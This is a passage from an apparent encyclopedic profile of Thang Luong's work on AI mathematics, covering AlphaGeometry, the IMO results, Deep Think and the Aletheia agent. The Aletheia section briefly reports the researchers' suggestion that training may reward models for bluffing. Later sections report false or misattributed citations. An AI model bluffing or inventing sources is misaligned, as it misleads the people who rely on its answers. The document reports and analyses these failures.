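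Still, the 11 extra problems in the Nature paper are poor evidence that finding constructions requires a trained model, because random guesses and a better engine gained about as much. The case for a trained model is stronger on harder problems, where *GenesisGeo* (2025) warns that purely symbolic search can become inefficient as the number of possible constructions grows. HAGeo solved only two of the 22 hardest problems in its own collection, even with 8,192 attempts each, but AlphaGeometry solved none of them despite its trained model.

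The amount of training data also seems to matter less than it first appeared, when AlphaGeometry used 100 million examples. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) describes a system that solved 22 of the 30 olympiad problems after training on only 100,000 invented ones, though it started from a much larger model that already had mathematical training.

### AlphaGeometry 2

The second version, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, changed every major part of the system. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) describe four main changes in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*.

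- A wider language. The first version could express 66% of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and the second can express 88%. It added moving points, sums of angles or distances, and questions that ask for a value. It still cannot express inequalities, solid geometry or figures with an unspecified number of points.
- A faster engine. On 25 hard problems, the average running time fell from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4.
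- Shared search. Several searches run in parallel, some deep and narrow, others shallow and wide. When an attempt fails, it adds any facts it proved about the original figure to a common store for the other searches.
- A Gemini-based language model. The team trained models of several sizes on about 300 million theorems, from larger figures and with longer proofs. Half of the examples contained constructions, compared with 9% before. The models also receive a list of what the engine has already deduced.

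The new engine can also handle two names for one point. This helps, for example, in proving that lines a and b meet on a circle. The language model can propose a new point where line a crosses the circle. If the engine proves that this point also lies on b, it must be the point where the lines meet, which completes the proof.

AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of 50 problems (84%), compared with 27 (54%) for its predecessor. The set covers all 45 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, some of them split in two, and the average gold medallist would have solved 40.9. Six of the eight it failed were problems its language could not express, and the other two usually call for advanced techniques that its engine lacks. It also solved 20 of a second set of 30, drawn from the hardest problems that experts had proposed for the IMO but the contest had never used.

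The paper also helps to separate the model's contribution from that of the search. The model's suggestions are useful mainly because the system can test so many of them. The engine alone solved 16 of the 50 problems. Without a search, the system solved two of the 26 problems that needed constructions when it used only the model's most probable suggestion, and nine when it used 32 varied suggestions. But with a full search, a model trained for only 250 steps solved 27 of the 50, as many as the complete first AlphaGeometry system.

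Luong is again the last author and one of three corresponding authors, with Trinh and Yuri Chervonyi. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), credits Luong with leading the AlphaGeometry 2 effort overall and Trinh and Chervonyi with leading its development.

Other groups have since passed its score by small margins. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a ByteDance geometry solver that solved 43 of the 50 problems. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes InternGeometry, a language-model agent that solved 44 after training on only 13,000 examples. *Aristotle* (2025) reports that the company Harmonic used AlphaGeometry's approach for the geometry part of its own olympiad system, with an engine up to 500 times faster than the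 original AlphaGeometry's.

### The 2024 olympiad

Google DeepMind gave the geometry problem from the 2024 IMO to AlphaGeometry 2 and the other five problems to AlphaProof. In AlphaProof, a neural network suggests proof steps in Lean, a search explores them, and Lean checks each one. AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove about 80 million formal statements, most of which a Gemini model had translated from ordinary mathematics. For a very hard problem, it generates many variants and trains on them before returning to the original. It did not attempt the geometry problem because Lean's library lacked basic notions such as the incircle, the circle that touches all three sides of a triangle.

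AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version. The problem concerned a triangle ABC with incentre I, the centre of the triangle's inscribed circle. The program added a point E on line BI so that angle AEB was a right angle, which created the similar triangles it needed. AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, including one that only five contestants solved. The programs solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the four proofs by the IMO's rules and gave each full marks. The total was 28 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

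The systems met the silver-medal standard in the quality of their proofs, but they did not work under contest conditions. Experts translated the problems into formal language by hand, which took more than a day for one combinatorics problem. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the judges had agreed to this because they cared mainly about whether the systems could solve the problems once formally stated. AlphaProof then needed two to three days for each problem it solved, while students have nine hours for all six.

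Three of the four solutions came from AlphaProof, whose paper Luong did not co-author. He contributed the fourth, to the geometry problem, which earned 7 of the 28 points. That summer he also led a separate experiment with a Gemini-based system that reasoned in ordinary language, so the problems did not have to be translated. This approach reached gold a year later.

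## Gemini Deep Think: olympiad gold, research mathematics and Luong's public views

AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof needed people to translate each olympiad problem into a formal language. Gemini Deep Think, a mode of Google's Gemini models, reads the problem and writes its proof in ordinary language. This removes the translation step but also the exact checking that a formal language allows, so a person or another model has to check whether the proof is correct.

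### What Google has disclosed

Deep Think explores several lines of reasoning at once and can combine them before it answers, which Google calls parallel thinking. An ordinary reasoning model follows one chain of thought to its answer. For the 2025 IMO, the team trained the model with new reinforcement learning methods, according to Luong and Lockhart. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The training data included multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. The team also gave the model a curated collection of good solutions and some general hints on approaching IMO problems.

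In an August 2025 interview with Lam for the news site VnExpress, Luong said that earlier models had learned mainly from final answers. Final answers are easy to mark, but a model can reach the right one by a bad argument, and olympiad graders want a proof. His team therefore gathered worked solutions, including some from contests around the world, with help from about 30 former medallists. He would not disclose how much data they used.

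### The 2025 olympiad

Deep Think solved five of the six problems perfectly and scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. By Lam's count, 67 of the 630 contestants reached that threshold. Deep Think worked from the official problem statements within the students' limit of 4.5 hours a day. IMO coordinators graded its proofs by the same criteria as the students' work, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the graders found them "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow".

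The IMO certified the answers but did not examine the model or how Google ran it. Google is the only source for the claim that the system kept to the time limit, and for Luong's statement that it had no internet access or external tools.

Luong led the overall technical direction of the IMO effort and coordinated it with Edward Lockhart. The announcement names another 35 leads and key contributors, and credits a separate Deep Think team with the underlying research. Lam describes Luong as the leader of Deep Think's development, a broader role than Google credits him with.

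Luong said in the interview that in the last weeks before the contest, the team already had a strong system but wanted a better one, which required more computing power than Google had to spare. He showed evidence of the likely gains to three other teams and to senior leaders, including Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and they agreed. That left a week to put a new training algorithm in place. He called the most intense part "four magical days", which the team spent in the spirit of "YOLO", or "you only live once". He said everything could have collapsed if the change had failed.

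The technical details of the gamble are unclear. In Lam's English text, "four core formulas were grouped together", whereas earlier models had processed them separately. The Vietnamese *công thức* means both "formula" and "recipe", so if Luong and Lam spoke in Vietnamese, Luong may have meant that the team merged four training recipes into one. The official announcement does not mention the episode or include any measurement of the change's effect.

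### The dispute with OpenAI

OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that its model had reached gold level, also with 35 points. Google announced its result two days later. Luong complained to Lam that OpenAI had not published its model's reasoning and that IMO judges had not graded it. He said Google had held back its news out of respect for the competition.

IMO coordinators graded and certified Google's proofs, as Luong and Lockhart reported. Official grading matters because experts can disagree about whether to accept a step in a proof written in ordinary language, and the coordinators have a common standard for such cases. But OpenAI published its proofs, so other mathematicians could check them.

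Other details in the interview do not hold up:

- Luong said that Deep Think finished on 14 July. The students sat the two papers on 15 and 16 July, so he may have meant the day the team finished preparing the model.
- He contrasted OpenAI's silence about its reasoning with Deep Think's, which he said Google had shown in full. Google's announcement links to finished solutions, and OpenAI published finished proofs too.
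- He said that Google's model had by then been in public use for two weeks. On 21 July, Luong and Lockhart wrote that Google would first give a version to trusted testers and only later to subscribers. The public release came on 1 August, so the remark fits the time of the interview better than the time of the contest.

None of this affects the score, but a perfect score surpassed it a year later, at the 2026 IMO in Shanghai. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported full marks for a model from RedNote, the Chinese social-media company also known as Xiaohongshu. *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (ABC Color, 2026) reported the same result for a Huawei system.

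### More computation for each problem

Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, rather than to train. A system that explores lines of reasoning in parallel can use more compute by exploring more lines. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested how far this helps, with Luong as one of three project leads. They used IMO-ProofBench Advanced, a set of 30 IMO-style problems that the team had also used to prepare for the 2025 contest. They ran Deep Think without tools, only once per problem at each level of compute to avoid selecting lucky results, and had human experts grade the proofs.

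Scores kept rising as computation grew by orders of magnitude, then levelled off. Training also mattered. A January 2026 version needed about a hundredth of the computation to match the version that won gold six months earlier. Luong and Mirrokni (2026) reported in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* that the January version scored up to 90%.

With very large amounts of computation, the January version also solved Problem 6 from the 2025 IMO, the only problem Deep Think had missed, losing seven points. It also solved the two combinatorics problems that AlphaProof had failed to solve in 2024, one of them with a minor mistake. Feng and colleagues warn that all three problems had been public for some time, so the model could have already been exposed to them.

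The approach was much weaker on FutureMath Basic, Google's internal set of PhD-level exercises. More computation still helped, but Deep Think reached only about 38%. Mathematicians who assessed it found that mistakes and hallucinations (plausible but false statements) limited its use in the longer arguments that research requires. The team concluded that more computation alone would not be enough.

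### Aletheia

Their answer was Aletheia, a research agent built on Deep Think and named after the Greek goddess of truth. It consists of three parts, each of which makes its own calls to a Gemini model:

1. The Generator writes a candidate solution.
2. The Verifier reads the candidate and judges it correct, in need of minor fixes or critically flawed.
3. If the candidate is correct, Aletheia returns it. If it needs minor fixes, the Reviser amends it and sends it back to the Verifier. If it is critically flawed, the Generator starts again.
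4. The loop ends when the Verifier approves a solution or the attempts reach a preset limit. Aletheia can then report that it found no solution.

A model can find errors in its own work that it missed while writing. The team observed that it does so more often when it is given the finished solution without the reasoning that led to it. Feng and colleagues suggest that training may reward a model for bluffing, or that a long chain of reasoning may lend false support to its conclusion.

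Aletheia scored 93% on IMO-ProofBench Advanced, and 95% with a newer base model. On FutureMath Basic it scored about 46%. It returned solutions to fewer than 60% of those exercises, and more than 82% of the returned solutions were correct. Mathematicians who have to check every proof by hand may find a system that often returns no solution more useful than one that always answers.

A direct comparison also favoured Aletheia. The team gave Deep Think 13 research problems, chosen because Aletheia had answered them correctly. Deep Think solved eight, using the same base model and about twice the computation. The comparison probably overstates the gap, because Deep Think might have solved other problems on which Aletheia failed. Feng and colleagues cite a similar, earlier solver-and-verifier loop, built outside Google by Huang and Yang, that brought GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to gold level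 on the 2025 IMO problems.

### 700 problems marked "open"

Failures are seldom announced, so published successes are a poor guide to how often such a system works. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), with Luong and Quoc Le as principal investigators, reported failures as well as successes in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved conjectures, which Thomas Bloom has catalogued online since 2023. In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia on all 700 that the site then listed as open. Its Verifier accepted 212 answers, which mathematicians then checked.

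| Outcome | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Valid, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct, but a solution already existed | 9 |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 |
| Too ambiguous to mark | 12 |
| **Total** | **212** |

Of the 200 answers that the mathematicians could mark, 68.5% were wrong even though the Verifier had approved them. Another 50 were valid answers to unintended readings of the problems, and these were often trivial. Aletheia did not have the site's conventions and confused different technical meanings of the same term. In one case, Erdős himself had misstated the problem.

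Searching the literature took the team longer than checking the proofs. They at one point counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to four as they found earlier ones. One "open" problem closely resembled a question from a 2012 test for choosing China's IMO team. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had settled another, apparently without its authors knowing that Erdős had asked the question. In four of the nine problems that already had solutions, Aletheia seems to have found its own, though the idea may have come from its training data. Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism".

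Two of the four new solutions settle only part of their problem, and a third follows immediately from published results. The most interesting solution is to problem 1051, on whether certain rapidly converging series must add up to an irrational number. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original proof. Four accepted it, and one thought a key step was too loosely justified. They still disagreed after discussion, so the paper uses a proof from another run. Aletheia, Deep Think and human mathematicians later generalised the result in a separate paper.

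In a second test, Aletheia used newer base models to attempt FirstProof, a set of ten problems that mathematicians took from their own unpublished work and released in February 2026, a little over a week before posting the solutions. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) reported in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that it solved six by majority expert opinion and returned no solution for the other four. The six counts the better answer to each problem from two runs. One run got four of its six answers right and the other got five. On one problem, only five of seven experts accepted the proof. Aletheia's team organised the grading, and some of the graders had ties to Google. OpenAI's internal model produced five solutions that experts regard as correct, but with some human guidance.

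### How significant were the results?

Feng and colleagues proposed one scale for the significance of mathematics done with AI and another for how much of the work the AI did. They rated their own results as follows.

| Level | Meaning | Results involving Aletheia |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty, at the level of a contest or student exercise | Three of the new Erdős solutions |
| 1 | Minor novelty, not enough for a research paper | Erdős problem 1051 |
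| 2 | Publishable in a reputable journal | Five papers |
| 3 | A major advance, fit for one of the top five journals | None |
| 4 | A landmark, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | None |

Level 2 covers most papers that professional mathematicians write. Of the five papers, the team counts only one as essentially the AI's own work. That paper calculates eigenweights, constants in arithmetic geometry that Tony Feng and two colleagues had worked out only in some cases. Aletheia found a general method using algebraic combinatorics, a field unfamiliar to the three mathematicians. Feng posed the questions. He also wrote the final text, because the team believes only people can be accountable for a paper.

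In February 2026 Luong and Mirrokni wrote that they did not claim any result at Level 3 or 4. In May an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites that result and an article about the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials. A short social-media post had announced that the Jacobian conjecture was false.

### What Luong hopes for and worries about

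Luong treats mathematics as a route to more general abilities. He told Lam that after Google released Bard, his team asked, "why not give Gemini higher reasoning ability?" Chatbots could write poems and love letters but mostly imitated human expression. In the 2025 announcement, he and Lockhart predicted that agents combining fluent language with rigorous reasoning would help advance knowledge "on the path to AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

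He expects such systems to discover "new mathematical laws, new physics theories and new medicines". He admits that he misjudged the pace of progress, having once thought that AI would take a long time to solve IMO problems. Besides students' reliance on AI, he mentions "some concerns" in the interview about humanoid robots, because they are physical machines and not just algorithms, though he leans towards optimism. The interview does not cover alignment, catastrophic risk or regulation.

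He said Deep Think had grown from a diligent student into a creative one, but the Aletheia paper, which he co-led six months later, attributes the agent's successes to clever technical manipulation and wide knowledge rather than to what mathematicians would consider genuine creativity.

His most testable idea is that mathematics can reduce hallucination. He said he chose mathematics to force AI "to reason step by step with rigor". The results on research mathematics support this only in part. Mathematicians complained that Deep Think hallucinated on harder material even after it had reached gold-medal level. A model without internet access cited a nonexistent paper to support a proof about a type of knot. Training it to search the web made invented papers much rarer, but it still misreported real ones. In one answer, it credited a 1976 paper on prime numbers with a "classical result" that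 the paper does not contain. In their announcement, Luong and Mirrokni credit web search with preventing false citations, which is more than the research paper supports.

These errors suggest a limit to the argument. Rigour can expose a step that does not follow from the one before, but someone still has to look up whether a particular paper contains a particular theorem. Many questions in medicine or law also depend on facts that must be looked up. Aletheia's ability to stop without an answer when it cannot verify one might be more useful there than its skill at proofs, but none of the Aletheia studies tested it outside mathematics. Separate work with Deep Think on 18 problems, mostly in computer science but also in economics and physics, produced useful results. However, experts guided the model, and many of the results were proofs or counterexamples that they could check.

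In August 2026 Quoc Le, Jeff Dean and others left Google to found Discovery Loop. Le had supervised Luong's internship in 2014, advised the 2025 IMO effort and led the Aletheia project with Luong and Feng. Dean was among the project's sponsors. Luong's staff profile lists him as head of the Superhuman Reasoning team.
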